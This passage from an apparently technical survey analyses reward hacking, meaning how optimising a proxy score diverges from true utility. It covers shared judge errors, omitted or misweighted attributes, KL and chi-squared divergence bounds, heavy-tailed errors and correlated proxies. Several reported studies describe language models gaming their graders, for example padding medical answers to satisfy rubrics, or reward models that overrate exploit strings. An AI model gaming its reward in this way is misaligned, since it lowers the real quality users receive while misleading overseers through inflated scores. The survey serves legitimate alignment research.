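In the last row, the variance penalty lowers the answer's score well below the lowest score any model gave it. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues note that with five models and normally distributed scores, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. They present no experiments, and their formula helps only if the spread of scores reflects the real uncertainty.

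### Errors that all the judges share

An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members make. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c that all J judges share and a part u that is independent for each judge. The judges may be reward models or language models that grade answers. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

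expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Adding judges averages out the independent part of their errors, u, but leaves the shared part, c, unchanged. Disagreement between judges depends only on u, so penalising disagreement does not reduce shared errors. If c is large and u is small, the judges agree closely even though they are all wrong.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, for light-tailed errors, the score of the answer chosen from K candidates exceeds its true utility by at most √(2v log K) on average. If the errors are normal, v is the variance of the judges' average error. If each judge's error has variance 1, half of it shared with the other judges, the limit for the best of 32 answers is 2.63 with one judge, 2.04 with five and 1.86 with infinitely many. When they measured the errors of real judges, an ensemble of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

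They also tested how well five judges could select correct answers to GSM8K problems from 32 attempts by a language model that solved only 3% of problems per attempt. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer for 36.7% of the test problems. The plain average of the five judges found one for 10.0%, and the best single judge for 7.5%. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8%, but the difference from the plain average was well within the margin of error, and no other rule clearly beat the plain average. Averaged over all the judges, using five instead of one raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. This is a single task with a weak model, so the benefit may be quite different elsewhere.

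Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became too short, those optimised for quality became too long, and assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for choosing lists of items to show to users, subtracts a penalty for disagreement between reward models trained on different parts of the data. The paper states that this penalty does not correct biases that all the models share.

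Analysing the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If an answer's true utility were one point lower and every judge overrated it by one point more, the scores would be the same. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of true utility, such as an automatic check of the answer.

If the outside measure is noisy, its noise cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem, provided their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Such measures may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab used two reward models from different families, the rank correlation between them was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

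## Proxies that leave out or misweigh what is valued

Judges may share an error because they all leave out the same thing. If five judges score medical answers for completeness and none scores them for brevity, they will agree that a very long answer is best. The omission does little harm while an answer can become more complete without becoming much longer. Once it can't, the agent can raise its score only by making the answer much longer, so the error grows as optimisation proceeds.

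Economists know this problem from employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer rewards a task it can measure, this affects the effort employees put into tasks it cannot measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that the employer may therefore do better to reward the measurable task less precisely than it could.

### The attribute model

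Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world by a list of attributes, each of which is a number that measures something people value. Their model has four parts:

- True utility V depends on all the attributes and rises whenever one of them rises.
- A cost function C also rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C is at most zero, so resources are limited.
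- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The proxy U rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

The agent moves gradually through feasible states until U is as high as resources allow. Its route is otherwise unrestricted.

Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose each attribute has a lower bound of zero, the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, and the system always changes the attributes in pairs.

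| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy U | True utility V | Error U − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | −14 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0 |

The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86. The error is zero in the final state, which is the worst of the four. A constant error would do no harm, as with the examiner who adds ten marks to every script. Here the error rises by 10 between the best state and the final one, which is why the final state scores higher on the proxy.

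### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. If diversity ended above its bound, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue. This would raise the proxy score, so the system would not yet have maximised it.

This proof uses only the proxy and the cost function, so, as Neth points out, it also covers a proxy that merely correlates with what people value. Suppose people care only about x, and the agent maximises y because the two were correlated in the past. If both need the same resources, the agent moves them from x to y until x is at its minimum, and the correlation disappears.

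The theorem depends on the assumption that every attribute costs resources. In a published review of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer complains that such assumptions are "doing a lot of work" without much discussion. They can easily fail. If users leave a platform that makes them miserable, revenue depends on some level of well-being. A system that maximises revenue will preserve that much, so the theorem applies only to well-being beyond that level.

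An attribute can also reach its minimum without harm. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, x + y is at most 5, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

### When the loss has no limit

A second theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the condition under which leaving out an attribute can cause an arbitrarily large loss of true utility. Ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and are worth at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every level u. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction eventually either runs out of resources or falls below u. Neth's example with x + 2y doesn't meet this condition, because an agent can go on exchanging x for y forever.

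If the condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy, every omitted attribute k and every utility level u, optimising the proxy leaves true utility at or below u, provided that k's lower bound is low enough.

1. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. Starting from that state, lower k and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The new state has a higher score. This step needs room for k to fall, which is why its lower bound matters.
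3. The first state had the highest score of all those worth at least u, so any state with a higher score is worth less than u.
4. An agent that maximises the proxy ends with a score at least as high as the new state's, and therefore with a true utility below u.

Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be maximised along a route that keeps returning to states whose true utility is at or above some fixed level.

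Compactness follows naturally from diminishing returns. An attribute's sensitivity is the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, (∂V/∂s)/(∂C/∂s). Compactness holds if V and C are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive level, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and approaches zero. Raising one attribute further and further then means giving up more of the others for ever smaller gains in true utility.

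Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the recommender example meets the theorem's conditions, but the loss there is limited. Because the constraint squares each attribute, a well-being of −7 uses as many resources as one of 7, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. True utility therefore never ends below 14.14, however low the bounds are.

### Neth's two-attribute example

Neth tests the theory on a smaller case. People value two things, say happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources require that

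2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

| State (x, y) | Resources used, out of 20 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 16 | 6 |
| (3.32, 3.32), the best state | 20 | 6.64 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 20 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0), the highest proxy score | 20 | 4.25 |

Near the end, the agent makes very bad trades. Going from (4, 2) to (4.17, 1), it gives up one unit of beauty for 0.17 of happiness, and it then gives up the next unit for only 0.08.

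The final state, worth 4.25, is worse than a start at (3, 3) and better than a start at (2, 2). Even if the agent starts at (2, 2), it may lose most of what it gains. If it uses up the spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty, it first reaches (4, 2), which is worth 6, and then falls to 4.25.

The ideal proxy loss, the regret relative to the best state, is 2.40 (6.64 − 4.25, calculated before rounding). The actual proxy loss, measured from the status quo, is 1.75 for a start at (3, 3) and −0.25 for a start at (2, 2). Neth uses the ideal loss to decide whether a better objective is worth pursuing. Here, finding and maximising the true utility function is worthwhile if the effort takes away less than 2.40 units of utility.

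Compactness holds here, but Neth criticises it on two grounds. First, it does not guarantee that true utility falls, because that also requires a low enough lower bound. With a bound of zero, an agent that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. If beauty could fall to −10, the same agent would end at a true utility of about −5.7.

Second, compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Every feasible state has at least that much utility, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the bounds on attributes are ignored. This exclusion is a problem because proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1, keeps states in the same order. The proxy still leads to the same bad corner, but compactness fails.

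### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some omitted attribute is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its minimum in the status quo, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the status quo.

Maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so the ideal loss is positive if Minimal Balance holds, and the actual loss is positive if Actual Balance holds. In the two-attribute example, Minimal Balance holds, while Actual Balance holds when starting from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

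Minimal Balance is easy to accept when a proxy leaves out many things, because it fails only if an ideal world could have the least possible amount of each. Neth compares the attributes to parties in a negotiation, where a fair settlement would give something to at least one absent party. The ideal year for the department that maximises its publication count surely includes some significant papers.

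Actual Balance is more demanding, because it depends on how good things already are. In the two-attribute example with equal starting values, it holds only if the status quo already uses more than about 44% of the resources. If people are starving, a policy that maximises food production and ignores everything else may still improve their lives. Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that the world is at least somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. This defence is less convincing for a failing university department than for one that works.

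Actual Balance is also a stronger assumption than necessary. In the recommender example, the starting state is worth 16, but a state without any diversity, or without any well-being, can be worth up to 17.3 if the other three attributes share the resources. Actual Balance therefore fails for both attributes, yet maximising the proxy makes things worse because it removes diversity and well-being together. It would be enough to assume that the starting state is better than any state in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their minimum.

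Neither condition measures how large the loss is. Both depend only on which states are better than others, or on which are best, so they hold for the rescaled utility between 0 and 1 as well as for x + y, even though the ideal loss on the rescaled utility is only 0.013. The conditions also concern only the state where optimisation ends, which an agent might take a very long time to reach.

Some evidence on shorter runs comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks one by one. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% for correctness or things it should avoid. Three stronger models compared medical answers from before and after training. They rated the trained model's answers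 higher on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the original model's higher on 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality, on a seven-point scale | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Overall quality therefore fell below its starting level, as Actual Balance predicts for the long run. These results come from training with an accurate checker, so the main problem was probably the rubric rather than mistakes in applying it. In science, training with the same checker lowered overall quality by only 0.31. Language models made all these judgements, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding the missing criteria would fix the problem.

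### All the right attributes with the wrong weights

A proxy that includes every attribute people value must also weigh those attributes against each other. Cross and colleagues, whose earlier theorems concerned proxies with a few wrong scores, also study proxies that rise with each valued attribute but weigh them differently than people do.

Maximising such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. For any state off the frontier, another feasible state has at least as much of every attribute and more of at least one, so it has a higher score. The theorem is that, if the feasible states are bounded, then for every point on the frontier, including the one people value least, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and has its only maximum there. The proof constructs a surface of equal proxy scores that touches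 the feasible region only at that point.

In one example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients increase satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. Some proxies that reward both meals and satisfaction lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though the owners may hope for a compromise.

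How wrong the weights must be to cause a large loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Let m be the number of meals, in tens, and q be satisfaction from 0 to 10, and suppose m² + q² can be at most 100. If people value m + q, the best possible result is 14.1. Optimising a proxy that gives satisfaction half its proper weight still yields 13.4, while optimising one that gives it a tenth yields 10.9. On a curved frontier like this one, moderate errors in the weights reduce true utility only slightly.

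Now suppose the limit is m + q ≤ 10 and people value √m + √q, so they want some of both. The best result is 4.47, with m and q both at 5. An agent that maximises the proxy 1.1m + q produces ten units of meals and no satisfaction, which is worth only 3.16. The proxy m + 1.1q leads to the reverse, also worth 3.16. When the proxy is a weighted sum and the frontier is straight, adjusting the weights mostly changes which attribute the agent sacrifices.

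This may help to explain a result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained the language model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics whose score was a weighted sum. Rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, judged by physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Before training, the researchers edited answers to 300 cases to see what the score rewarded. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase could change it.

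Changing the weights left appropriateness at 25.3. Giving credit only when a whole group of criteria held, with their wording unchanged, raised it to 34.9, still far below the untrained model's score. Part of the remaining loss comes from omission, because no criterion stopped the model from burying urgent advice under unrequested text. The effect of training on a weighted sum also varies by field. In writing, it raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the paper does not establish why.

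The trade-off theorem is weaker than the theorem about omitted attributes in one important way. Optimising any proxy that omits an attribute drives that attribute to its minimum, but only some proxies with wrong weights lead to a bad point on the frontier. Complete catastrophe is also harder to produce, because the worst feasible state would have to lie on the frontier. Cross and colleagues call feasible regions where this happens "not terribly natural". In a restaurant, for instance, the worst state is to serve no meals and satisfy nobody, and optimising a proxy that rewards both meals and satisfaction never leads there.

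### Updating the proxy

A proxy that eventually fails may still be good at the start. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality are at first seven times as sensitive as diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to reward them. All four are equally sensitive when each reaches 5. If the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are at 7 and diversity and well-being are at 1, the second pair becomes seven times as sensitive as the first, and the designers should reward it instead.

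In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's procedure, a person sees the current state at regular intervals and gives the agent a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the agent off. Without further assumptions, the person gets the best guarantee by switching the agent off immediately, because otherwise it might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the person can react.

They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise the proxy. They also assume compactness, smooth functions, diminishing or constant returns in V (concavity) and non-decreasing marginal costs in C (convexity). Suppose the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and values them as V does when the omitted attributes are held at their current levels. Any small enough increase in the proxy then raises true utility,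 because the agent is moving resources from where they do less good to where they do more.

The guarantee holds only near the current state, so the person must update the proxy before the agent leaves that neighbourhood. In the proof, the gain is proportional to the distance moved and to the gap in sensitivity, while the possible loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance. As the gap closes, the safe distance shrinks, and the person must update the proxy more often or slow the agent down.

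The guarantee also requires a gap in sensitivity between the attributes inside the proxy and those outside it. In the recommender example, it would fail at the start if the designers could reward only one attribute, because revenue and engagement quality are equally sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a different rule that, when repeated, converges to the highest feasible true utility. The proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others constant.

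Neth replies that the remedy requires the same measurements that people lack when they resort to a proxy. Any attribute may have to enter the proxy at some point, so all of them must be measurable, and finding their sensitivities requires knowledge of true utility. One of the NeurIPS reviews had already objected that a designer who knew the true utility function could simply give it to the agent. The same review questions whether the agent should hold omitted attributes constant, since an agent whose proxy omits a tree's height would have to keep cutting the tree as it grows.

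The objection is strongest for things that nobody can measure at all. For the rest, the procedure only requires the person to know which attributes matter most in the current state, not to have a complete utility function. For example, it may be obvious that a platform has become too uniform even if nobody could say exactly how much diversity is worth. But once diversity becomes the target, the agent still needs a score for it, and that score is another proxy.

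Retraining a learned proxy is a practical version of the same idea. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran simulations with a gold-standard reward model as true utility. Overoptimisation decreased as successive reward models became more accurate, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimisation always remained. The most robust method was to restart from the original language model in each round, which left less room for optimisation. These results show what updating can achieve when a gold standard exists, but they do not answer Neth's objection.

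## Bounding harm by distance from the tested actions

An updated proxy is reliable only near the state for which the designer chose it. Designers can apply the same reasoning to a proxy that never changes. They test the proxy on actions drawn from the base distribution, find that its average error is small, and then limit how far the agent's policy can move from that distribution. If the limit is tight, large errors cannot become much more common than they were in the tests.

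Since V = U − X, the gain in average true utility equals the gain in average score minus the increase in average error. The designer can measure the score, so an upper bound on the increase in error gives a lower bound on the gain in true utility.

### Three bounds

Suppose the new policy π only takes actions that π₀ sometimes takes, and let w(a) = π(a)/π₀(a) be the factor by which π changes the probability of action a. Then the average error under π is the average of w(a)X(a) under π₀.

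The simplest bound uses the largest ratio. If errors are never negative and w is at most W, then wX is at most WX for every action, so

average X under π ≤ W × average X under π₀.

If no action becomes more than 100 times as likely, the average error grows at most a hundredfold. If errors can be positive or negative, the same bound applies to their average absolute size. Quantilisers, the subject of the next section, rely on this bound.

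A second bound uses the chi-squared divergence. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the error under π₀. Because w averages 1 under π₀,

increase in average X = average under π₀ of (w − 1)(X − μ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence and the average of (X − μ)² is σ², so

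increase in average X ≤ σ√χ².

The KL bound takes one more step. For any positive number s, the average of exp(sX) under π₀ is at least the average of exp(sX)/w under π. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so

log(average of exp(sX) under π₀) ≥ s × (average X under π) − KL.

This is useful only if the average on the left is finite, which requires light tails. For normal errors, the left side is sμ + s²σ²/2. An error for which the left side never exceeds this is called sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. Rearranging gives an increase in average error of at most KL/s + sσ²/2, which is smallest at s = √(2KL)/σ:

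increase in average X ≤ σ√(2KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound of this form on how much tuning can raise a language model's reward. It also shows how the bound carries over from the proxy to the true reward, after subtracting a term for the proxy's errors.

If all errors lie in a range of width M, they are sub-Gaussian with parameter M/2, and the bound becomes M√(KL/2). Wahi derives this bound by another route and notes that it can be loose. When KL exceeds 2, the bound is greater than M, the largest increase possible. The KL divergence must be between distributions of outputs. The number of words changed in a prompt can't be used instead, because a small edit can change the outputs a great deal.

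### The bounds on one case

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent chooses at random from some fraction of the actions. The last column below shows what happens if errors are normal and the chosen actions are the ones with the largest errors.

| Fraction chosen | Largest ratio | χ² bound on added error | KL bound on added error | Added error in the worst normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
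| 50% | 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Selecting the top 1% of actions gives a χ² divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6. The KL bound is much lower under strong selection because it requires stronger assumptions about the error.

Suppose instead that the proxy overrates one action in a hundred by 1 and scores the rest correctly. The standard deviation is again about 0.1, and the average error is 0.01. An agent that chooses only the overrated actions raises the average error by 0.99, the most the chi-squared bound allows. The ratio bound is also exact, since it limits the agent's average error to 100 × 0.01 = 1. The KL bound is 0.99 rather than 0.30, because this error is sub-Gaussian only with a parameter of about 0.33.

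For best-of-n sampling, χ² is at most n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or roughly n/2, so the added error is at most about σ√(n/2). *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a lower bound on regret that also grows as the size of the reward model's error times √n, up to logarithmic factors, so best-of-n sampling can't have a much better guarantee without further assumptions about the error. The proxy score can't be used to detect this problem, because with n = 100 the chosen answer outscores a random one 99% of the time, whatever the size of the error.

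### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback gives no protection if the error is heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

For example, suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion draws. Consider a policy that raises their total probability to 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This adds at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the average score. The divergence is

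KL ≈ 0.001 × log(10⁹) − 0.001 ≈ 0.02.

More extreme errors add even more to the score per unit of KL. Errors above a trillion add at least a million to the score if the agent raises their probability to one in a million, and the KL is about 0.00004. The penalty depends on the logarithm of the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, so making an action a billion times as likely adds only 20.7 to the penalty for each time the agent takes it.

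The policy acts like the base policy almost all the time, and if true utility V is light-tailed, its average hardly changes when the KL divergence is tiny. The result extends to language models that write one token at a time, as long as the score depends only on the finished text.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, score and KL would more likely both keep growing, which might still allow true utility to rise. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. Suppose an agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits use up more of the KL allowance, leaving less for the other two. Once the score is very high, the agent loses less of it by letting quality fall back than by exploiting the proxy less often.

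Their positive theorem requires the true utility V and the error X to be independent and light-tailed, and V to have no upper limit. The average true utility of the best penalised policy then grows without limit as the penalty λ approaches zero. That policy reweights actions by exp((V + X)/λ), which equals exp(V/λ) times exp(X/λ). Because V and X are independent, the policy reweights V exactly as it would if the score V + X contained no error.

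If V and X are both normal with variance 1 and λ = 0.5, the policy reaches an average of 2 for both, at a KL of 4. A perfect proxy would give the same average V at a KL of 2. The extra KL is wasted on raising X, which does no harm. If the error X is heavy-tailed instead, the average of exp(X/λ) is infinite for every λ, and no best policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of real reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed, and also searched for strings that Starling 7B-alpha scores too highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's own answers. But the language model would produce that string with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from the language model and gain only about 0.02 in average score, far less than ordinary selection could achieve at the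 same KL. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings, so it does not rule out a better exploit.

### Penalising chi-squared divergence

The policy that gained 1,000 points for a KL of 0.02 has a chi-squared (χ²) divergence of about a million. A limit on χ² would exclude it, but the error has infinite variance, so other policies within the limit could still exploit it. If errors instead exceed t with probability 1/t³, their standard deviation is 0.87. A policy with a χ² of at most 1 can then add at most 0.87 to the average error, while a limit on KL still allows an unlimited increase.

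Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons. The answers compared come from the reference policy, their base distribution, so the reward model is least reliable on answers that this policy rarely produces. They measure how well the data cover another policy by the average of w under that policy, which equals 1 + χ².

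With a chi-squared penalty, the number of comparisons needed to compete with a given policy is proportional to that policy's own coverage figure. If a good policy has a coverage figure of 5, poor coverage of other policies does little harm. With KL-based methods, the number of comparisons needed can depend on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

The ratio w rises exponentially with the score under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a chi-squared penalty. If scores span a range R and the penalty is λ, the largest ratio can be about exp(R/λ) with KL but only about 1 + R/λ with chi-squared, up to a constant factor. For R/λ = 10, these are about 22,000 and 11.

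Huang and colleagues implement the idea with a one-line change to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They replace log w with w + log w. The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the best penalised policy, and the constants in the guarantee grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The ideal penalty also depends on quantities the developer does not know.

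*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergences to bound the gain in score. The divergence of order α is the logarithm of the average of w^α under π₀, divided by α − 1. Order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and the divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1. The paper proves that a limit on the divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in score, provided that the probability of a score beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but power laws do not. The theorem limits how much the score can rise, but it doesn't show that true utility rises.

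In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a small reward model as the proxy and used a stronger one as a stand-in for true utility. The proxy's scores were not heavy-tailed. To make them so, the researchers raised the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking but exaggerates the extremes. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off.

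A similar contrast appeared when a model learned to produce nonsensical token sequences that exploit a reward model. However, every penalty had a coefficient of 1, and a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL for the same policy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which developers could also get by raising the coefficient on KL.

### Correlated proxies

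The chi-squared bound requires the standard deviation of the error, measured on a common scale. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use a correlation instead of this standard deviation. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

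This definition excludes two cases that a looser one might include. Maximising −V lowers true utility, but −V was never a reasonable proxy. And an agent that improves on the base policy is not hacking, even if it falls far short of the best policy. The definition also allows the proxy's error to be unlimited in states the base policy never visits. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars influence traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the autonomous cars are optimised for average speed, they block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely but the cars on the ramps never arrive.

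To derive their lower bound, rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The difference U − rV then has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². Applying the chi-squared bound to this difference and rearranging gives

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in U − √((1 − r²)χ²) ).

A weaker correlation increases both the factor 1/r and the penalty, and the net effect is to lower the largest gain that the bound can guarantee. At a χ² of 1, this maximum is 0.27 standard deviations for r = 0.5 and 0.63 for r = 0.9.

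Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy and find the worst one for each policy. Their bound is

gain in V ≥ r × gain in U − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in U)²).

Gans's three-output example, where the correlation is 0.88, shows how the two compare. The changes below are in the original units of V.

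| Rule | χ² | Actual change in true utility | First lower bound | Worst-case lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.96 | +0.137 | +0.091 | +0.132 |
| Top 4% | 12 | −0.093 | −0.097 | −0.093 |
| Maximum | 49 | −0.343 | −0.373 | −0.343 |

A designer who knew the correlation could therefore approve the top half without measuring V under the new policy. The guarantee does not hold for the two stronger rules, where the actual loss is the largest consistent with the correlation.

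For a single choice among actions, some small shift towards high scores always makes the bound positive. This may not hold when the agent cannot control which situations it faces. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example where some policy improves both U and V but no policy has a positive bound. Maximising the bound is still safe in such cases, because the base policy has a bound of zero and the agent can keep to it.

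### Distance over the states a policy visits

For an agent that acts repeatedly, small changes in its actions can add up. Suppose the base policy has a one in 10,000 chance per step of making an irreversible mistake, and a new policy has a one in 100 chance. The KL divergence between their action distributions at each step is only 0.036. But over 500 steps, the base policy has about a 5% chance of making the mistake, while the new one has a more than 99% chance.

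Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure distance between occupancy measures, which give the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is close to the base policy in its actions but leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range, which the occupancy measure captures. They also prove that, in general, almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the whole reply counts as one action, so the distance between action probabilities is the same as the distance between occupancy measures.

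Occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and estimated the ratio w from its output. They tested several penalties in five environments, including a pandemic simulation whose proxy omits the political cost of restrictions and a diabetes care task whose proxy favours cheaper treatment. In the tomato-watering gridworld, the proxy rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. For the chatbot, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one.

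The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better. Traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
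| Proxy, χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below that of the base policy in every environment. Switching from action probabilities to occupancy helped most in diabetes care, where it recovered 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, compared with 11% in the pandemic simulation. For the chatbot, the difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

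Selecting the best coefficient required the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. Liu and colleagues instead chose the correlation r that gave the best worst-case return, though they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. They also found that the original method had trained its second network too little, so the policy still entered states that the base policy never visited, and that more training reduced this. Their own method gave higher worst-case returns, but these exclude trajectories that enter such states, where the true reward could be anything.

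### Rare errors and the base distribution

All these guarantees depend on a value for the error or the correlation under the base distribution, and rare actions can dominate that value without appearing in any test. Suppose a proxy's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, but it overrates by 100 a single action that has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn. The true standard deviation is about 0.1, almost entirely because of that action. A tester who draws 10,000 actions has a 99% chance of missing it and therefore estimating about 0.01.

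A policy within a χ² limit of 99 can take the overrated action 1% of the time, which raises the average error by 1.0. The tester would expect a rise of at most 0.1. The inequality holds, but the tester put the wrong number into it. Instead of drawing more samples, a designer can cap the scores or search deliberately for overrated actions, as Kwa and colleagues did.

The base distribution must also be acceptable in itself. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the base policy is nearly optimal, any policy with a positive bound is nearly optimal too. But if the base policy is dangerous, the bound guarantees only that the new policy is no more dangerous on average. Sometimes no suitable base policy exists, for instance because nobody has yet performed the task safely.

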